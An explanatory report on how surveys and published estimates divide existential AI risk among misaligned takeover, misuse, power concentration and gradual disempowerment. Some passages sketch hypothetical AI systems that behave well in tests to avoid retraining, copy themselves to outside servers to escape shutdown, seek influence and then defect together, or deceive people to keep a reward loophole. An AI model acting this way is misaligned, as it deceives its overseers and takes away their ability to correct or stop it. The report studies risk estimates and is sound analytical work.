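# How published estimates divide AI risk among misalignment, misuse and power concentration

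## The four sources of AI risk and how a total is divided among them

Many researchers, company heads and forecasters have published a probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to catastrophe for humanity. This number is informally called p(doom), and people often give one without saying which outcomes it covers. Far fewer have said what they expect to cause the catastrophe. Two people who both answer 20% can be worried about different things. One might expect AI systems to slip out of human control, while the other expects the systems to obey their owners and worries about what the owners will do with them.

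Total AI risk is the probability that AI leads, by any route, to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Most of the causes people name fall into four categories: misaligned takeover, misuse, power concentration and gradual disempowerment. Dividing the total means estimating how much of it comes from each category.

### The four sources

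An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, explains that this can happen when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or when the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In a misaligned takeover, the same sort of error in a far more capable system leaves misaligned AI in control of the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. For example, a company might let such a system run its data centres and most of its research. The system could behave well in tests to avoid retraining and copy itself to outside servers, so that nobody could switch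 it off by the time anyone noticed.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI does what its user asks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its discussion of misuse with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in a 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. A cult with the same hope and a capable AI model might get step-by-step help in making a pathogen, which, unlike a gas, keeps spreading by itself. Hendrycks et al. cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude.

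Power concentration means a small group of people gaining lasting, unchecked control through AI. This can happen suddenly, in an AI-enabled coup. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, and the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could remove this need. In the report's fictional example, set in 2030, Dr Nathan Reeves heads a US government AI project and replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later generation. The military then buys drones and tanks that run on those systems, and one day combat robots surround the White House, as Reeves wanted.

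Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and tend to answer less to their populations. If AI did most of the work, firms that kept humans in charge would lose out to firms that did not, tax revenue would come from AI profits, and companies would spend some of those profits on shaping policy. Elections would continue but decide less and less. All this could happen while each AI system followed its instructions, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that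 aligning individual systems would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

War and accidents have no fixed place in this scheme. Hendrycks and his co-authors put war, along with mass automation, under competitive pressure between nations. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin counts war as misuse and judges it the largest threat in that class. In a four-way division, war usually falls under misuse or a remainder called "other". Accidents tend to go into the remainder too, or to be left out. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of an AI agent that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs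 maintenance. They think ordinary safety engineering can handle most such mistakes, and that severe harm from them is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and his co-authors also include a permanent dystopia. Kulveit and his co-authors go further, arguing that humanity could suffer an enormous loss of potential just by losing the ability to direct resources to ends it chooses, even if people lived no worse than they do today.

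"Catastrophe" is a broader term than "existential catastrophe". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies it to events on the scale of several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic in this sense, but not existential if civilisation recovered. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill comparatively few people and still be existential, though not everyone accepts that human rule of this kind is bad enough to count. The choice of outcome therefore affects the share of risk assigned to each source. Estimates of extinction alone include very little risk from power concentration, while estimates of mass deaths include a good deal of misuse from which humanity would recover.

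### Three ways to report a division

Suppose a forecaster puts total AI risk at 20% and thinks that each possible catastrophe has exactly one source. She can report an absolute probability for each source, and these add up to 20%. She can also report each source's share, which is the percentage of the total risk that comes from that source, and the shares add up to 100%.

| Source | Absolute probability | Share of the total |
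|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | 50% |
| Misuse | 4% | 20% |
| Power concentration | 4% | 20% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2% | 10% |
| Sum | 20% | 100% |

The third method is to suppose that an AI catastrophe has happened and ask what caused it. The answer is a conditional probability:

P(source given catastrophe) = P(catastrophe from that source) ÷ P(catastrophe)

For misaligned takeover, the conditional probability is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, the same as its share. The two figures always match if each catastrophe has only one source, but they answer different questions. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used the conditional form in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then give the probability of each of five scenarios and an "other" option. Researchers can answer this equally easily whether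 they think the total risk is 0.5% or 50%.

Readers need the total to convert a share or a conditional figure into an absolute probability. For example, two forecasters might both attribute half of the total risk to misaligned takeover. If one puts the total at 20% and the other at 2%, their probabilities of misaligned takeover are 10% and 1%.

Averaging creates a subtler problem, because the result depends on whether shares or absolute probabilities are averaged. Suppose a third person's total is also 2%, but misaligned takeover makes up only 10% of it, an absolute probability of 0.2%. The mean of this person's share and the first forecaster's is 30%. The mean of their absolute probabilities for misaligned takeover is 5.1%, which is about 46% of their mean total of 11%. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. Averaging shares weights every respondent equally, while averaging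 absolute probabilities gives more weight to people who are more worried.

The choice of outcome can change the shares just as much. Suppose the first forecaster expects humans to die out in half of her takeover and disempowerment cases, in all of her misuse cases, and in none of the cases where a small group seizes power. Her extinction risk is then 10%, made up of 5 percentage points from takeover, 4 from misuse and 1 from disempowerment. Misuse's share rises from 20% to 40%, even though her underlying estimates are the same.

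### When two sources overlap

All of this arithmetic assumes that each catastrophe has one source, an assumption that easily fails. In a variant of the Reeves story, he plots as before, but his AI systems are misaligned and help him only because a human figurehead is useful to them. A few years later, they no longer need him. Commenters discussing *AI-enabled coups* raised nearly the same case and wondered whether it should count as a human takeover or an AI takeover. Such cases may not be rare. One commenter observed that a coup leader has to trust AI systems in order to seize power and cannot easily have humans oversee them, since most humans would oppose the plan.

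Suppose that 2 of the forecaster's 10 points for misaligned takeover come from stories like this. Misaligned systems feature in 10 points' worth of catastrophe, and seizures of power now feature in 6, the original 4 plus these 2. Add up the four sources and the result is 22%, although the total is still 20%. The sum has counted the shared cases twice. For any two causes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

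and a plain sum leaves out the last term. Conditional answers go wrong in the same way: 50%, 20%, 30% and 10% make 110%. To get back to the total, the forecaster needs a rule about which cause gets the credit. The table gives her figures, in percentage points, under three such rules and under none.

| Source | No rule: count every cause | Credit whoever started it | Credit whoever ends up in control | Split the credit evenly |
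|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Misuse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Power concentration | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The share of misaligned takeover runs from 40% to 50% depending on the rule, and that of power concentration from 20% to 30%.

We can't settle the choice here by crediting the cause without which the catastrophe would not have happened. If the machines had been loyal, Reeves would have ruled permanently, and if Reeves had been honest, the misaligned machines might well have found another way to take power, so neither cause passes the test. A test of this kind also makes it unclear which catastrophes belong in the total. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing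 AI differently. A reader noticed that this definition technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one, but did not know whether respondents had understood it that way.

Even a division with a clear rule does not show how much the total would fall if one source disappeared, because the sources affect one another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. Some of the commenters on AI-enabled coups thought that a human seizure of power would make a later AI takeover much less likely, partly by ending the race to build stronger systems, but others replied that the international race could continue. Residual risk, the risk that would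 remain if humanity avoided misaligned takeover, therefore needs its own estimate.

### How published classifications file the same scenario

A forecaster might borrow one of several published classifications of AI risk instead of inventing her own, but they put some risks in different categories. One example is a coup by the head of a leading AI company, who orders the company's own systems to help him.

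Hendrycks and his co-authors sort risks by whether the cause is intentional, environmental, accidental or internal to the AI. The four corresponding categories are malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A coup is intentional, so they class it as malicious use, along with bioterrorism. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the two in separate categories. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) has one category for "misuse for seizing power", with a dictator or a rogue corporate actor as the example, and another for "misuse for destruction".

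The coup does not fit easily into any category of the Google DeepMind scheme. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, and they define misalignment, too, as harm against the developer's intent, but in this case the developer is the plotter. The coup is not a mistake, because the systems know what they are doing. Nor is it a structural risk, because those are defined as harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented, and a change of heart in the plotter would have prevented this one. The coup fits under misuse only if one treats the company as having intentions that its head betrays. This gap is not really a flaw, since Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the kind of safeguard that works against them and say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

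Other schemes group the risks from these four sources differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction only when it is active, meaning that AI systems themselves undermine human control. It covers passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI too much, partly in its chapter on systemic risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" one of five categories, alongside misuse and crime, and excludes military AI. Because that category is defined by severity, it can't be used to divide existential risk by cause. After reviewing more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic and existential AI risk, Chin called the way they sort it "fairly subjective".

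The word "misuse" probably needs the most care. Martin uses it for every existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than from AI systems acting on their own, so it includes totalitarianism, war and the slow decay of institutions. He calls takeover by a misaligned AI an "accident" risk, while Hendrycks and his co-authors use "accident" for something closer to the Chernobyl disaster. Under Martin's definition, the forecaster's misuse figure would include power concentration and most or all of gradual disempowerment, and would rise from 4% to as much as 10%, half of her total.

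## Surveys of machine learning researchers: concern about particular scenarios

A survey can divide total AI risk only if the same people estimate both the total and its parts. The largest surveys of machine learning researchers have instead covered how much concern particular scenarios deserve, what worries people most, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The answers, including those from the best-known of these surveys, therefore don't show how researchers would divide the total.

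### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found 18,459 working email addresses. About 15% of those people replied. The group offered each respondent $50, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to accept.

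Some respondents may have recognised the group's name anyway. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who led the work, checks for this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. Nearly everyone estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, while 1,345 people rated their concern about eleven scenarios. The extinction question came in three wordings, and each person saw only one, so nobody estimated both the total risk and the part that comes from losing control of AI. Because the subsets were random, each is a fair sample of the respondents, and its smaller size is no reason to distrust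 the results.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists those results as "coming soon". The latest published answers in the series therefore date from a few months after GPT-4's release.

### The eleven scenarios

Respondents rated whether each scenario deserves no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The table is sorted by the share who chose "extreme", but the percentages shown combine "substantial" and "extreme", so the fourth row can have a lower figure than the fifth.

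| Place | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers control their populations with AI | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by favouring certain people | 71% |
| 5 | Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
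| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend time with AI systems instead of each other | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and humans decide less | over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning | over 30% |

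The two scenarios about misaligned goals ranked seventh and tenth of eleven. Only six scenarios, including the top five, worried more than half of the respondents, so at least one of the misalignment scenarios did not. Scenarios about authoritarian control, inequality and dangerous tools ranked much higher.

Each percentage in the table is the share of respondents who were worried about a scenario. Respondents could worry about every scenario, so the percentages can total more than 100%, and the top five alone add up to 382%. The ratings therefore don't show that machine learning researchers see misalignment as a small part of AI risk, well behind misuse and power concentration.

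The ratings also mix several judgements. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and readers can't tell which from the answers. Respondents may also have considered how much attention a problem already gets, since the survey asked how much concern each scenario deserves. A researcher who thinks that the big AI companies are already working hard on misaligned goals, but that nobody is doing much about inequality, could reasonably rate inequality higher. Another part of the survey shows that researchers distinguish between a problem's importance and the value of working on it. After reading a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but most respondents did not think it more valuable to work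 on today than other AI problems.

The gap between concern and existential risk is probably widest for disinformation. Suppose a researcher is 99% sure that AI will flood the world with false information, but sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance that this would permanently ruin humanity's future. Disinformation then adds about 0.01% to her estimate of total AI risk. If she also sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe from badly set AI goals, and thinks half of such catastrophes would be existential, that adds 5%, about 500 times as much. She could still rate her concern about both as "substantial", or rate only disinformation "extreme" because she already sees it every day.

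False information might also cause harm indirectly, for instance by helping a would-be dictator win power. That catastrophe would usually fall under power concentration in a four-way division, so even a researcher who was very concerned about disinformation might not give it a separate share.

Misaligned goals may have ranked low partly because respondents doubted they were likely. Grace and her co-authors asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Respondents thought "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Many arguments for misaligned takeover depend on that trait. Yet respondents' answers were not at all low when they were asked directly about extinction from loss of control.

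### The extinction questions

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording of the probability questions. For the general question, in the first row below, respondents were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other three questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

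| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that the middle respondent answered 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against misreading it to mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

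The second and third rows can't be used to divide the risk between misalignment and other causes. The third row covers inability to control AI, which is close to misaligned takeover, though it could also include people gradually handing over decisions. Subtracting it from the second row should leave the risk from everything else. The result is minus 5 percentage points, which is impossible because every catastrophe that comes from failing to control AI also comes from AI.

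Medians can't be subtracted in this way even when the same people answer both questions. Take three imaginary researchers:

| | Total risk | From loss of control | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Cara | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Subtracting the medians suggests that 8 points of risk come from other causes, but the median answer for other causes is 2. Dividing the medians produces an even larger error. The median for loss of control is a fifth of the median total, but the median share is 83%. Ann attributes all of her risk to loss of control, and Cara attributes 83% of hers. Calculating these figures correctly requires each person's pair of answers, which AI Impacts does not have.

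Means are better for this comparison because, with random assignment, the difference between two groups' means is a fair estimate of the average difference within one person. Here that difference is also negative, at −3.2 percentage points (16.2% minus 19.4%). Given how widely the answers varied, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

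The wording probably raised the answers. People often judge an event more likely when a question supplies a cause for it, and "human inability to control" AI supplies one. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans lost control. The format seems to matter too. When respondents were asked to spread 100% over five outcomes, they gave extremely bad ones a mean of only 9%, although that category should include everything in the extinction questions. If wording can shift the mean by several points, the figures don't show whether researchers attribute nearly all of their extinction risk to loss of control or a sizeable share to other causes.

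The second row may also not represent total AI risk, because some respondents may have left out power concentration. A permanent dictatorship run by humans would disempower most people, but arguably not "the human species". Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that it is unclear what mix of extinction and other disasters respondents had in mind, and that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

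Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the survey and later regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond safety specialists, but it provides little evidence about which catastrophe researchers expect.

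The AI Impacts page *Scenarios and supporting arguments* lists four mechanisms: malign AI agents, bad human actors with more power, destructive mistakes with new technology, and harmful competition. It describes the argument about malign agents as the most suggestive, "though not watertight", and the arguments about bad actors as raising the risk, "but not massively". It gives no probability for any of the four.

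*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, likewise notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find plausible. It also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, how machine learning researchers divide risk among scenarios would partly reflect which arguments they had come across.

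### Asking for one worry

A larger survey instead let researchers describe their worries in their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They thought that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their views. So they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

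Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. A separate "misuse" category had 9.9%, but it covered incorrect or inappropriate use in general, so malicious use is the closer match to misuse as a source of existential risk. Misinformation had 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, alignment and control 4.0%, power concentration 3.9%, existential risk 3.4% and disempowerment 1.0%.

These percentages are an even poorer guide to shares of existential risk than the concern ratings are. The small figure for existential risk is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about something that is happening now. The categories also mix causes with outcomes, so someone who fears extinction by misaligned AI could belong under alignment, existential risk or both. Much of the malicious use that respondents described was far from existential. One respondent in that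 category worried about armies and profit-hungry companies using fairly "stupid" AI, and said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence.

The two teams have argued over whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different stages of the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% started it, about 5% finished it and about 4% were included in the final dataset. In the AI Impacts survey, 14% reached the last question. A low response rate doesn't prove bias, but it leaves more room for it.

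In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators.

### Probabilities for separate risks

By 2026, expert panels had begun to estimate probabilities for separate AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probability that risks within their expertise would cause different levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions.

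The table shows the mean probability of catastrophic harm for six of the 24 risks, first if governments and companies carry on as they are, then if they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
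| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | over 5% |

Here misalignment is roughly level with power centralisation and a little behind weapons and cyberattacks. The estimates are too uncertain to rank them firmly. For example, the 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

The study also shows that an overall rating can hide large differences between risks. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated false information 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, but they thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Severity also differed from the experts' choices of their top three concerns, where overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by severity.

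Even so, nobody can turn the table into a division of existential risk. The 24 business-as-usual probabilities add up to at least 250%, because one catastrophe can involve several risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one would happen. Their top item, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so it combines sources that a division has to separate. A disaster costing $100 billion may also fall far short of ending humanity's potential.

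The experts' numbers may also be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest figures from its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events), surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. Saeri's experts gave a higher probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, within a slightly shorter period and mostly with a stricter threshold. Part of the gap may come from comparing means with medians, and from the institutional damage that only the Delphi study counted, but the gap is large enough to make the absolute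 figures doubtful.

For much larger disasters, the institute's panel gave these median probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years:

| Speed of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the current figures to use for expert opinion on AI catastrophe, but they cover only deaths, so they leave out a bloodless seizure of power and many forms of gradual disempowerment. They also depend on the speed of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the panel's earlier results, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. A reader disputed that summary of the answers, and the table has no row for moderate progress.

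The institute asked about causes only for the smaller events. Forecasters most often expected those to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation less often. The causes of an accident that kills 50 people are a poor guide to the causes of an existential catastrophe, since a power grid failure can easily cause the first but probably not the second.

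On a separate question related to power concentration, the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. That would be a grave loss of freedom for hundreds of millions of people, but it could be reversible. The question also didn't cover how much of the change AI would cause.

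The panel came closest to properly dividing risk when it compared AI with other dangers. Forecasting Research Institute staff asked the same people for the chance of a catastrophe from AI and from any cause, then calculated each person's ratio. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The same method would also work for dividing AI risk among misalignment, misuse and other sources. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* had already asked safety researchers to divide AI risk in this way, though it surveyed a much smaller group.

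## Surveys of AI safety researchers: how they divide the risk

The fullest attempt to have researchers divide AI risk by cause is a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020. They sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) answered. They published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Some later work, including Martin's report on misuse, incorrectly dates the survey to 2019. The respondents estimated the total risk as well as its parts, so the survey avoids the main problem with the AI Impacts figures.

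### The five scenarios

Survey respondents had to assume that an AI catastrophe had occurred and judge what had caused it. The options were the five scenarios that people in the field had discussed most, plus "other scenarios".

Three of the scenarios involve misaligned AI. In the first, "Superintelligence", a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's book, which also describes many other scenarios. Clarke and colleagues later thought the label was a mistake.

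The next two scenarios come from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In part 2, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote about the survey in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, explains that nobody would notice at first because behaving well is the best way for such a system to stay switched on and be put in charge of more. Later, when something weakens human control, many systems stop behaving well at the same time, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence.

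Part 1 describes a less dramatic scenario, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Alexander's example is a robot policeman built to reduce the crime rate. It might find that making crimes hard to report works better than preventing them, and then deceive anyone who might close the loophole.

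In the last two scenarios, people cause the catastrophe. "War" means a war between humans that ends in existential catastrophe and would not have done so without developments in AI. For instance, one country might attack another because it expects the other to gain an overwhelming military lead from AI. "Misuse" covers every other existential catastrophe that people cause by intentionally misusing AI, such as terrorists releasing an AI-designed virus.

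### The results

The full paper was never published, but some of its figures were. The table gives the mean probability for each scenario and shows which of the four sources of risk the scenario most closely matches.

| Scenario | Mean probability | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 16% | Misaligned takeover |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% | Misaligned takeover |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% | Misaligned takeover or gradual disempowerment |
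| War and misuse together | 26% | Misuse, perhaps some power concentration |
| Other scenarios | 25% | Mixed |

The three scenarios with misaligned AI got about half of the probability, war and misuse together about a quarter, and everything else the remaining quarter.

The 26% for war and misuse is probably a little low. According to the published summary, the mean for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together should come to at least about 30%. Most likely, 26% is what remained after subtracting the other figures from 100%. But the means need not add up to 100%. Clarke mentioned in a reply to a reader that the survey asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a slightly different group. Scaling everything to add up to 100% would give war and misuse roughly 29% to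 32% and the three misalignment scenarios 45% to 48%, which doesn't change the overall picture much.

The medians are easier to misread because they don't add up to 100%. They were between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", a total of at most 82.5%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% between them, which leaves 50% for war, misuse and "other" if that person's answers added up to 100%. Martin instead adds the medians for those last three and gets around 40%.

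Individual answers varied a lot around these averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. As a benchmark, Clarke and colleagues imagined six equal camps, each certain of a different option, whose answers would differ from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average. The real figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, so respondents disagreed substantially but were well short of total polarisation.

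The respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain"). Correlations between scenarios were weak, so the respondents did not fall into obvious schools of thought.

### How the list of options may have shaped the answers

People who divide probability among listed options tend to give each a similar share, especially when they are unsure. Three of the six options were about misaligned AI, so a respondent with no opinion could have given misalignment 50% by splitting evenly, the same as the median respondent gave it.

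A tendency to divide the risk equally among the options can't fully explain the result, because most respondents' answers were far from equal, but it could have shifted the average. If the survey had offered one option for misaligned AI and four for human wrongdoing (war, bioterrorism, cyberattacks and dictatorship), misalignment might well have come out below half, even with respondents' beliefs unchanged. The 50% figure is better read as "a large part, but not nearly all" than as a measurement.

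The scenario in Part 1 of Christiano's essay adds to the uncertainty. Its AI systems are misaligned because they pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, but they need not seize power at any particular moment, and humans lose influence gradually. Counting this scenario as gradual disempowerment lowers the share for misaligned takeover by 18 percentage points, to 32%.

### What "other" contains

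"Other scenarios" had the highest mean and the highest median of the six options. Most of the scenarios that respondents described there had no public write-up at all. Martin, who had access to all the written descriptions, reports several recurring themes:

- automated infrastructure that becomes fragile and fails in a chain of crises;
- slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities;
- AI systems that are aligned in a superficial sense but cause harm nobody foresaw;
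- a world that AI makes too stable, with a very bad social order that nobody can change.

The second theme is close to gradual disempowerment. The fourth includes permanent totalitarian rule, which is power concentration. At least a few of the descriptions belong with misaligned takeover because they were variations on the three misalignment scenarios. No published figure splits the 25% among these categories. Misaligned takeover's total share would be about 74% if all of the 25% belonged to it, and 32% if none did and part 1 of Christiano's essay counted as gradual disempowerment. The true share is surely between these figures, and probably nearer the middle than the top, since only some of the descriptions were takeover stories.

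The survey provides no estimate of the risk from power concentration because the questionnaire had no option for it. Someone worried about a dictator with an AI-run police force could have put that under "misuse", as Alexander does in his summary of the options, or under "other". The lack of an estimate therefore doesn't show that safety researchers in 2020 thought the risk was negligible.

### Which catastrophes counted

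"Other" may also contain catastrophes that most people would not call AI risks. The survey's broad definition included even a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The "War" option required AI to have contributed, so a respondent who realized that such a war counted would have had to put it under "other".

Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that most participants never thought of them, though at least one did and remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected that the definition combines the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little, which call for opposite responses. Clarke and colleagues defended combining the two, arguing that humanity could avoid either by making different decisions about AI. Their position is coherent, but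 it makes the total broader than this report's definition of total AI risk, so the shares are harder to compare with later ones.

The paper also says that the scenarios were not cleanly separate and that readers should treat the results only as "signposts". In 2023 a reader nevertheless tried to work out research priorities from them, and concluded that helping powerful actors cooperate was about half as important as solving the hardest version of the alignment problem. Clarke advised against this because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one field of work could affect several scenarios. Better cooperation, he said, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

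### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk two questions, and 44 replied. He reported the answers in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would turn out "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

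| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | about 30% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | about 40% |

The second question excludes misuse almost by definition, because in misuse the AI system does what its user wants. This is true when a terrorist asks an AI system for a deadly virus and gets one, or when a dictator's AI police obey him.

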